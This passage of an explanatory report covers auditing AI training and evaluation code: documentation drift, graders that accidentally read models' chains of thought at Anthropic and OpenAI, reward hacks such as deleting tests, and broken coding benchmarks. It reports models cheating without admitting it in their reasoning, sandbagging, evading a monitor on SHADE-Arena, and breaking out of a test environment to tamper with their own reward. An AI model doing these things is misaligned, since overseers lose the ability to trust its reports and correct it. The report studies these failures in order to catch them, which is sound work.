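| Documentation that runs as a test | A sample page with the result the filter should give | That the described behaviour held when the test last ran |

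The evidence on comments is mixed. *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), a study of how people review documentation, cites earlier research finding that code reviewers spend more effort understanding a change than finding faults in it, and that knowing the author's reasons lets them understand it. *Comments on Comments* (2022) reports that reviewers frequently ask authors for clarification, which often leads to better documentation.

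However, *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found no correlation between typical comments inside functions and how well people understood the code. The two findings may be compatible. A comment about the ignored date wouldn't help a reader understand what the filter does, but it would help them judge whether the filter is right.

Design documents and decision logs are the most useful to an auditor because they can be written before the code, which lets the auditor check the code against them. If the log shows that the team decided against counting opt-outs only from the date they were made, and the code counts them that way, the auditor has found a departure from a decision and not just an odd choice.

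Some knowledge about a program may never be written down. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, recalls computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that the understanding of a program is mainly in the programmer's head. Knuth's approach depends on good prose being able to convey that understanding. If Naur was right, auditors will need to question the programmers as well as read what they wrote.

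### Prose that stops being true

Documentation drift, the gradual mismatch between prose and code, is the main way documentation fails. It happens easily because the computer doesn't run the prose, so a wrong sentence won't crash the program and has no effect until somebody relies on it.

A programmer can change code in a WEB file without updating the paragraph above it, and weave and tangle will both run normally. Knuth's claim that a program and its documentation are consistent in WEB because both come from the same source is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The typeset copy also tended to lag behind the file, since a 60-page program took about four minutes to typeset and programmers didn't reprint it after every edit.

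The best defence is to make part of the explanation run. Python, for example, can execute examples written inside documentation and compare the results:

```
A page we collected in 2023 stays out if its owner opted out in 2025.

>>> old = Page(url="https://example.org/a", collected=2023)
>>> list(allowed([old], {"example.org": 2025}, Counter()))
[]
```

The last line is the expected result, an empty list. With the engineer's edit, the filter would keep the page and the test would fail.

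Burke's system, notlob, keeps prose, code and tests of this sort in one file. It also supports property tests, which take a rule meant to hold for all inputs and try it on many generated ones. For the filter, the rule would be that no page in the output comes from a site on the opt-out list. Notlob also keeps a map of the names used in prose and code, and checks it for missing imports, unused references and likely typing errors. These checks do not cover the meaning of a sentence, and Burke leaves experiments to future work.

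A test can drift as well, if the engineer who changes the filter also changes the expected result. An auditor should therefore check the code's history for edits that changed a rule and its test together. The Axiom developer proposes that teams refuse any code change that lacks two paragraphs on why it exists, and review those paragraphs along with the code.

### Why prose written from the code cannot catch a departure

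Language models can now write much of this prose. Shi and colleagues at Google had models write short outlines for 30 Python functions from real projects and asked the functions' contributors to rate the outlines. The contributors rated 80 percent of the outlines from the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as completely correct and one of the 30 as incorrect. Newer models presumably do better. Shi and colleagues also built a prototype that updates the outline when a programmer edits the code, which would prevent the ordinary drift that occurs when code changes and its description doesn't.

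Outlines like these would help an auditor navigate unfamiliar code. But the tool changes the prose to match the code even when the code is wrong. After the engineer's edit, a correct outline of the filter would read "drop pages collected after their owners opted out". That would describe the program accurately but omit the promise, which was never in the code. If the tool had also rewritten the original paragraph, it would have deleted the only sign that something had changed. Shi and colleagues exclude some comments, such as those on tricky design details, as too important or complex to leave to AI.

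An auditor therefore needs a statement of intent that does not come from the code. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a framework around this comparison. It is meant for people who ask a model to write a program and cannot easily read the result. It works in layers:

1. A language model writes a Python program from the user's request.
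2. Fixed rules translate the program into restricted English, keeping its conditions, loops and variable names. A model supplies only short phrases for hard cases, such as calls to library functions. A free summary might leave out the very detail that is wrong.
3. The software links each requirement in the request to the matching lines of the description. A model then looks for mismatches, including requirements with no matching line and steps that nobody asked for, and puts questions to the user.
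4. Once the user has approved the description, automatic tools check the library calls and search for inputs that would break properties stated in it. A property of a sorting function, for example, is that the output is in order and has the same elements as the input.

If the developer's promise replaces the user's request, the edited filter should prompt a question at the third layer, because the promise covers older pages but the description has a condition on dates.

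Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues studied 394 bugs in programs written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two programmers judged that about 82 percent were recognisable from the English description alone. The others mostly concerned details of Python and its libraries. Between 44 and 47 percent of the recognisable bugs came from requests that left something unspecified, which the model filled in with a plausible guess.

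The main evaluation used 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 finance papers. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and the tasks. These figures overstate how well the method works, because a language model with access to the correct program played the user. The main study with real users had only eight participants and eight tasks. The links between request and description seem to matter most, because GPT-5.4's pass rate on a harder set of tasks fell from 91.9 to 72.3 percent without them.

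Nobody has tried the framework on AI training code, where it could produce too many questions. With GPT-5.4, it generated about one question for every four lines of code on the finance tasks. At that rate, nanochat's roughly 8,000 lines would produce around 2,000 questions, so an auditor would have to limit it to the code that bears on a claim. The framework also fails when nobody has stated the requirement. In one task, the tests required a particular logging tool that was not in the request. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a formal check shows only that the code satisfies a property, not that the property is what the user wanted.

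Sun and Staron's paper is less relevant here than its title suggests, because they did not ask models to write literate programs. They trained simple classifiers on 19 models' internal representations of short programs to identify each program's language and the task it solves. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, the best classifier identified the language 86 percent of the time and the task 75 percent. For OpenAI's largest embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison, the figures were 85 and 87 percent. They conclude that models with around a trillion weights can do literate programming. However, that size is their estimate, and recognising what a short program is for is much easier than explaining a training pipeline.

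### Do reviewers find more with the explanation in hand?

There seems to be no controlled comparison of people reviewing AI training code with and without documentation. Experiments on ordinary code have mostly varied other things. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several and adds its own, in which 29 professionals did 72 reviews with or without an automatically generated review to start from. In an earlier experiment on that list, with 85 participants, reviewers who were first shown other people's comments found some types of bugs they would otherwise have missed.

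The closest evidence is about software designs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, took 47 public design documents and planted nine defects in each. An AI reviewer then read either the document alone or the document with a scripted conversation in which the developer and an assistant had agreed on the design. In one example, they had agreed that chat commands should expire after 60 seconds, but the document gave five minutes.

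| Planted defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document contradicts a requirement that appears only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent on its own terms | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2 percent follows from the study's design, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reviewer could find without the conversation. The result for omitted decisions is more informative, and it held up fairly well when the conversation was about five times as long. Extra effort did not make up for the missing conversation. A five-stage review procedure from Google, also given only the document, took five times as long as a single reviewer and found slightly fewer of the defects.

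The reviewers were AI models, and Farrag's conversations stated each decision plainly, which real records seldom do. In an audit, the developer also controls the record and may have tidied it. But the pattern probably carries over to code, because no reader, human or AI, can notice when an agreement they have never seen has been broken.

An auditor might do best to read the code twice, first without the decision log, to check whether a stranger can follow it, and then with the log, to check whether it is what the team agreed to build.

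## Making rewards and graders traceable

A decision log for a training pipeline should record what each grader may read, because that choice can be a single line of code and can change what the model learns to write down. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep their graders from reading the models' chains of thought, but in 2026 both disclosed that some graders had read them anyway and that several models had finished training before anyone noticed.

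### From an attempt to an update

An RL environment is a task together with the tools the model may use and the code that scores the result. Training in one goes roughly like this:

1. The program gives the model the task, and the model writes several attempts. Each attempt has a chain of thought and an answer.
2. Code puts together the grader's input, usually the task, some scoring instructions (the rubric) and part of the attempt.
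3. The grader returns a score, which becomes the reward.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is called the advantage.
5. The program changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use groups of eight attempts, so the advantage of attempt *i* is:

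```
A_i = R_i - (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_8) / 8
```

The update multiplies the gradient for every token in the attempt by this number. The chain of thought is part of the attempt, so training changes how the model reasons even if the grader reads only the answer.

A leak of the reasoning happens at step 2, and it can be very small:

```
# Leaks the reasoning
grader_input = rubric + task.text + attempt.text

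# Intended
grader_input = rubric + task.text + attempt.answer
```

Here `attempt.text` is everything the model wrote, and `attempt.answer` is only the part after the reasoning. Both versions run without an error and return plausible scores.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a programming task and cheats in all of them by writing the expected results into the program. It admits this in only one chain of thought. A grader that reads only the answers misses the cheating and gives each attempt 8 out of 10, so every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing. A grader that also reads the reasoning might give the attempt with the admission a 4. The average falls to 7, so that attempt gets an advantage of −3 and the other three get +1 each. Training now makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it.

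### What developers lose when a grader reads the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour that the answer may not reveal. In 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which a model working on programming tasks discovered two reward hacks, ways of earning reward without doing the task, that affected nearly all its environments. A second model that monitored the first model's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. This kind of monitoring depends on the first model continuing to write down its plans to do so.

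A model's reasoning can affect its score even when the grader is checking a result, such as whether a spreadsheet is right. A grader that only compares numbers may be unaffected. But a language model grader often scores general conduct along with the result, and even one that scores only the result is likely to mark down an attempt if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

### The leaks at Anthropic

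The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research lists three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's reasoning). The earliest, involving Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from a misunderstanding, because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped uncover this by asking follow-up questions during an outside review. Later, a technical error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 percent of the samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

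Anthropic disclosed the largest leak in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had received the chain of thought in about 8 percent of that model's RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In some cases the graders were preference models, a kind of reward model. The leak affected tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office work tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

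In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The leaks it disclosed in 2026 concern newer models. But readers had no way to check the 2025 statement, and Anthropic evidently could not rely on its own code to follow the policy.

Redwood guessed that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, broadly fits this guess. It traces the leak to several misconfigurations, and it describes messy code that had built up over time and a company producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month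 and rebuilt the underlying code.

Even so, the company has had trouble finding every leak. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes August estimates ranging from 0.2 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, with several later models included. Anthropic calls these lower bounds, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below the one from April. It also admits that more than once it thought almost all the leaks were gone and then found others.

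The effect on the models is harder to establish than the leak itself. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. In April, Anthropic said it was plausible that the leak had contributed. By August, according to thezvi, the company believed that the leak had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model's reasoning. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, so the test result alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the leak.

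### OpenAI's scan and Redwood's review of it

Redwood Research's article on Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI later built a system that detects when a grader has access to the reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found such graders in the training of several recent models. These graders had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that this had probably done no harm, and it shared a draft of its findings with Redwood. Redwood responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

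OpenAI compared scores from graders that read the reasoning with scores from graders that did not, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a score for how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this second score was unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

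Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but the comparison of graders could have missed a small one. OpenAI found that giving a grader the reasoning changed its verdicts about as often as slightly rewording its instructions did. If rewording changes 3 percent of verdicts, which Redwood thinks plausible, a 1 percent effect from the reasoning would not show up. As a more sensitive measure, Redwood suggests dividing the average difference between the scores given with and without the reasoning by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

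The review then describes a case that would have passed both of OpenAI's checks. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the attempts that the affected graders scored, and the graders marked down only those attempts. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high.) The model could learn to leave out these mentions without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the monitoring score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

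Whether 15 attempts in a million could teach a model anything depends on the total number of attempts, and OpenAI treats the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens, of which the scenario would involve about 150 million. It argues that the affected share could still amount to more RL than almost any research on the question has used. Redwood based this argument on the larger, mistaken figure, so the correction weakens it but does not refute it.

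OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders read the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident it sounds, did not change substantially, and Redwood finds this compelling for those properties. However, a rare habit such as mentioning a bad goal might respond to training at a very different speed, which OpenAI did not test.

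Redwood concluded that the investigation had removed about 80 percent of the concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the leak had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals. Even in that case, it expected that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model, and later models that learn from its outputs might inherit the problem.

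The verdict also depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood thinks the post looks very reasonable to someone who assumes that the missing facts favour the company. It looks somewhat weaker to someone who counts only the published evidence, because OpenAI several times says that something is fine without showing why. It is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but an auditor who could count the attempts and search the old reasoning for such mentions would need to take much less on trust.

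### Code that keeps the reasoning out

Anthropic now requires every reward and environment to conform to an agreed specification. Such a specification should settle what may go into a grader's input, and the code can enforce much of it by storing the reasoning and the answer as different types of data:

```
@dataclass
class Attempt:
    reasoning: Reasoning
    answer: Answer

@dataclass
class GraderInput:        # the only fields a grader may read
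    rubric: str
    task: str
    answer: Answer

def grader_prompt(x):
    assert isinstance(x.answer, Answer)
    return "\n\n".join([x.rubric, x.task, x.answer.text])
```

`GraderInput` has no field for the reasoning. An engineer who wants a grader to read more has to add a field, and a reviewer can see that change in the code's history and ask about it. The assertion stops the program if somebody passes in the raw text of an attempt. A list of forbidden fields would be weaker because it would allow any new field by default.

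The weak point in this design is the function that splits the model's output at the marker that ends the reasoning. If the model reaches its length limit before writing the marker, a poorly written function may label the whole text as the answer. The function should reject such an attempt or return an empty answer. An auditor can then concentrate on this function and the list of fields.

A test can check whether the reasoning gets through by some other route. It puts a random marker string in the reasoning and looks for it in everything the grader receives:

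```
def test_grader_never_reads_reasoning(environment):
    marker = "marker-" + random_letters(20)
    attempt = Attempt(Reasoning(marker), Answer("42"))
    prompts = record_grader_prompts(environment, attempt)
    assert prompts                               # the grader did run
    assert all(marker not in p for p in prompts)
```

The developer has to run this test on every environment, using the code and settings of the real training run, because a misconfiguration would not show up in a simplified copy. Some graders read only the end of a long text, so the marker should appear in several places in the reasoning.

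The test also misses a leak if another model summarises the attempt for the grader, since the summary would drop the marker. Redwood Research proposes a check that can catch this, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and scores it again. If the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same attempt twice, the reasoning is probably reaching the grader. This check can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but happens to ignore it in the sample, so a developer should use it alongside the marker.

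Neither check helps when the model puts its reasoning in the answer, because the grader is supposed to read the answer. Redwood suspects that Claude models sometimes do this, and that it has affected their chains of thought more than the accidental leaks did.

### Logging and reading what graders receive

The developer should also log every grader prompt, with the score, the grader version, and an identifier for the attempt. A program can then search old prompts for passages from the reasoning, even in runs that finished before anyone thought to look for them. Storage should not be a serious obstacle, since even ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, would take up about 40 terabytes at about four bytes per token.

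Someone should also read part of this log. Redwood estimates that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8 percent leak, if the reader knew to look for reasoning. The table shows how well such a check would work at the rates thezvi quotes.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning (lower bound) | Chance that 100 random episodes include no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 0.5% |
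| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 82% |

The last column is the share of clean episodes raised to the 100th power, for example 0.949¹⁰⁰ for Mythos Preview. A person would have to read about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 percent chance of catching the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Reading can find large leaks, but small ones need automatic tests. Redwood thinks it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the large leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that caught most faulty environments before training. That was an outsider's guess, and Anthropic's month-long rebuild suggests that the full repair took much more work.

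### Rewards that a model can earn without doing the task

Even if a grader never receives a model's reasoning, a faulty reward can make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with one that did not. The faulty reward for programming went only to solutions that passed at least one test and failed at least one. Another rewarded answers that exceeded the task's stated word limit.

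Models trained on the faulty rewards exploited them in 87 percent of attempts on average, versus 5 percent for the other models. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18 percent of those cases. On the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. These faults were cruder than most real ones, because they rewarded the opposite of what the task asked. But the results show that an auditor cannot count on a model's reasoning to reveal a bad reward, and has to read the reward code.

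Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model a range of attempts with their rewards, had it describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added this description to the task during training. Models trained this way mentioned the real reward in their reasoning much more often, and the monitor's results improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. An auditor could compare such a description with what the developer meant to reward.

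Many faults are visible in the code. This reward is for a task in which the model repairs a program:

```
# The model can earn this without doing the task
def reward(folder):
    return 1 if run_tests(folder / "tests").failed == 0 else 0

# Harder to earn that way
def reward(folder):
    restore(ORIGINAL_TESTS, folder / "tests")
    return 1 if run_tests(folder / "tests").passed == N_TESTS else 0
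```

The first version checks only that no tests fail, so the model can pass by deleting the tests. The second restores the original tests and requires all of them to pass. The model can still cheat if it guesses the expected results and writes them into the program, so a developer would also want tests that the model cannot read.

A reviewer can check a reward without following every line by giving it attempts whose proper scores are known:

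| Attempt | Proper score | What a wrong score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed nothing | 0 | The reward pays for doing nothing |
| A person's correct solution | 1 | The task is impossible as set |
| The tests are gone | 0 | Missing tests count as passes |
| The program contains the expected results | 0 | The tests cover too few cases |
| A wrong answer, stated confidently | 0 | The grader rewards confidence |

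Anthropic's experience suggests that this sort of check is needed in addition to monitoring. The company reviews environments before training, which has caught many problems but not all. In a test on realistic reward hacks, the main part of its training monitor raised a serious alarm for about 90 percent of them. Anthropic says the ones it missed include doing only the part of a task that the grader checks and persuading a grader with a confident wrong answer. Both are easier to see in the scoring code, where a reviewer can look for what the grader leaves unchecked.

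During the freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer should therefore record who dismissed each warning and why, so that an auditor can recheck a sample of those decisions.

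To find out how much harm such environments can do, the company also trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models went as far. Because the training concentrated on hackable environments, the result shows what bad rewards can do rather than what they usually do.

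Training code can also apply a correct score to the wrong part of the model's text. thezvi describes an example from ordinary supervised training. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic prepared conversations in which bad behaviour was followed by an honest report of it, and meant to train only on the report. A bug gave all the model's turns a weight of 1, so training taught the bad behaviour too. Anthropic found the mistake and restarted from an earlier point. To catch such errors, a reviewer needs a printed example that shows which tokens the update applies to and their weights.

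Some environments come from outside companies, which makes them harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that these suppliers do not always know how developers use their products. One founder found it hard to say whether customers were training on the environments with RL or using them to produce example solutions. An auditor therefore needs both the supplier's scoring script and the developer's settings for it. Suppliers could also ship attempts with known scores alongside each script, so that the developer and the auditor can rescore them whenever the script or the settings change.

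## Making evaluation code runnable and its scores checkable

An evaluation works much like an RL environment, but developers use its scores to help them decide whether to release a model. The core of an evaluation program can be short. This one tests an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and acts through tools such as a command line:

```
def evaluate(model, tasks, limits):
    scores = []
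    for task in tasks:                                  # tasks
        env = fresh_environment(task)                   # tools and files
        attempt = run_agent(model, task, env, limits)   # harness and limits
        scores.append(score(task, attempt, env))        # scorer
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)                    # aggregation
```

The function `run_agent` passes the model's commands to the tools and returns their output until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Changing any line of this function can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

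### How one model gets different scores

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, has 500 tasks in which the model must resolve a reported problem in a public Python project. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the group's own runs, reports scores on only the 484 tasks that the group has validated on its machines. A model that solves 387 of them scores 80.0 percent, but 387 out of all 500 tasks would be 77.4 percent.

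The harness matters most in long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, gives the example of compaction. Compaction keeps the information a task still needs as the interaction grows, and GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used it.

The tools a model uses during a test can let it look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

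Limits on time, tokens and memory also affect scores. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that a computer's configuration can also shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results.

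The scorer determines which attempts count as successes. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Aggregation can even create a false trend. Some OpenAI tests give a model the same problem 30 times with a nudge toward some behaviour and 30 times without it, to see whether a monitor detects the effect in the model's reasoning. The researchers scored only the problems in which the nudge had made the behaviour more common. But if a nudge does nothing, chance alone will make the behaviour more common in about half of the problems, so those were scored too. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, trace an apparent decline in one test to this rule. They now use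 60 percent of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to score them. Under the new rule, too few problems qualified late in training to report any score.

### What the evaluation claims to show

OpenAI's guidance asks evaluators to state which kind of claim a test supports, because each kind needs a different harness.

| Claim | Harness and budget | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
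| The model can do a kind of task | The strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, effort and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared set-up and its known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for a stated kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack method and the effort allowed |

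An accurate score can lead to a false claim when the evaluation setup doesn't match what is being claimed. A simple shared harness may be fair for ranking two models, but its results cannot show that neither model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI says that if performance is still improving at the largest budget, the report should call the score a lower bound. It also recommends considering the cost of each success. An attack that works once in 50 attempts looks weak, but at $10 an attempt, each success costs an attacker about $500.

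The guidance also asks evaluators to check for five things that can distort a score:

- reward hacking
- refusals
- contamination, in which the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up
- broken tasks
- sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly

It is hard to rule out that a model is deliberately scoring low. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

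OpenAI has an interest in these rules because they cover auditors who test its models. It asks those auditors to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. That is reasonable because customers use Codex and reviewers can read the harness in its open-source command-line version. The guidance does not settle how to test whether a model tends to misbehave, which is a large part of what safety auditors want to know.

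### Can a stranger run the safety benchmarks?

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 language model safety benchmarks. They tried to include every one published between November 30, 2022 and November 1, 2024 on three topics: jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the model reads), and hallucination (the model making things up).

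The study first used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run the code in each repository, the online folder that holds a project's code. They spent up to four hours on each, following its instructions on a server with four GPUs. This took more than 220 person-hours. When the two researchers' results differed, the study kept the better one.

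The paper's abstract says that 39 percent of benchmark repositories run without modification and 16 percent have flawless installation guides. These are actually shares of the 31 papers, and only 27 of those had a public repository. Three of the 27 held no code. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | Papers | Share of all 31 | Share of the 24 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
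| Ran as published | 12 | 39% | 50% |
| Ran after the testers changed something | 9 | 29% | 38% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| No public code to run | 7 | 23% | – |

Half of the 24 benchmarks that published code ran without modification. The paper reports that 61 percent of repositories need modifications, but that figure includes seven papers that published no code. Five of the 24 benchmarks (21 percent) had flawless installation guides. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the author's computer.

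Repairs can make results hard to compare. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0 changed how programs call a model, and six of those had not properly adapted to the change. When the two testers hit the resulting errors, one rewrote the calls, while the other added a layer of code to translate them or altered the library itself. The code ran either way, but researchers who made these different repairs would report using the same benchmark.

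Researchers do not seem to choose benchmarks for the quality of their code. Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citations per day and found no significant correlation with the static analysis scores or with how often the code was updated. However, papers with code that ran had significantly more citations than papers without public code. The prominence of a paper's best-known author correlated strongly with citations (0.71). Because the study covers 31 papers and reports only correlations, it can't show that working code attracts users.

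An outsider may be able to run evaluation code and still be unable to repeat a result. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released the formula for their monitoring score and most of the datasets, but withheld the tests that use private or restricted data. Their example program runs on made-up model outputs. An outsider can check how they calculate the score but cannot reproduce all of their published results from the release.

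### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from a change that a project's programmers made. The model gets a description of the problem and the old code. It succeeds if its code passes the tests written for the original change and still passes the older tests. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500.

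OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. In one case, the original change had fixed three problems, but the description given to the model covered only one.

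A model that failed only these 82 tasks would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, which left little room for honest improvement. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection of the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could recite details of some original fixes or descriptions, so each had probably seen them in training.

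The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. In the other 362, the more likely fault is a test that accepts a wrong solution, which OpenAI's audit was not designed to find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found agents could pass 5.2 percent of the Verified tasks without a correct fix.

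OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers cited most often was overly lenient tests. They called about another 25 percent of the tasks broken, mostly because the tests or instructions would make a sound solution fail. A model that failed every task in this second group could not score above about 75 percent, yet the best score was 80.3 percent. Some models must therefore have passed tasks the engineers thought unfair, by a lucky guess, from memory or by copying from the commit history.

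### Other audits of agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the scoring, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. Some of the faults were large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
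| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | Overstates correct programs by 31 points |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates one agent by 28 points |

An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35 percent on the same airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing.

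Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The model flagged major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of flagged faults, 42.2 percent, and mathematics the lowest, 13.2 percent. Safety tests often rely on another model or a scoring guide to judge the answers, which leaves more room for error than checking a number.

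The true rates may be lower, because human reviewers fully confirmed only 73 percent of a sample of 56 major findings. The tool also missed some faults. On one benchmark, it found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers had fixed independently. On eight benchmarks, the tool also read the logs of past attempts, and it flagged major faults in more tasks than when it read only the task files, since some faults can show up only when a test is run.

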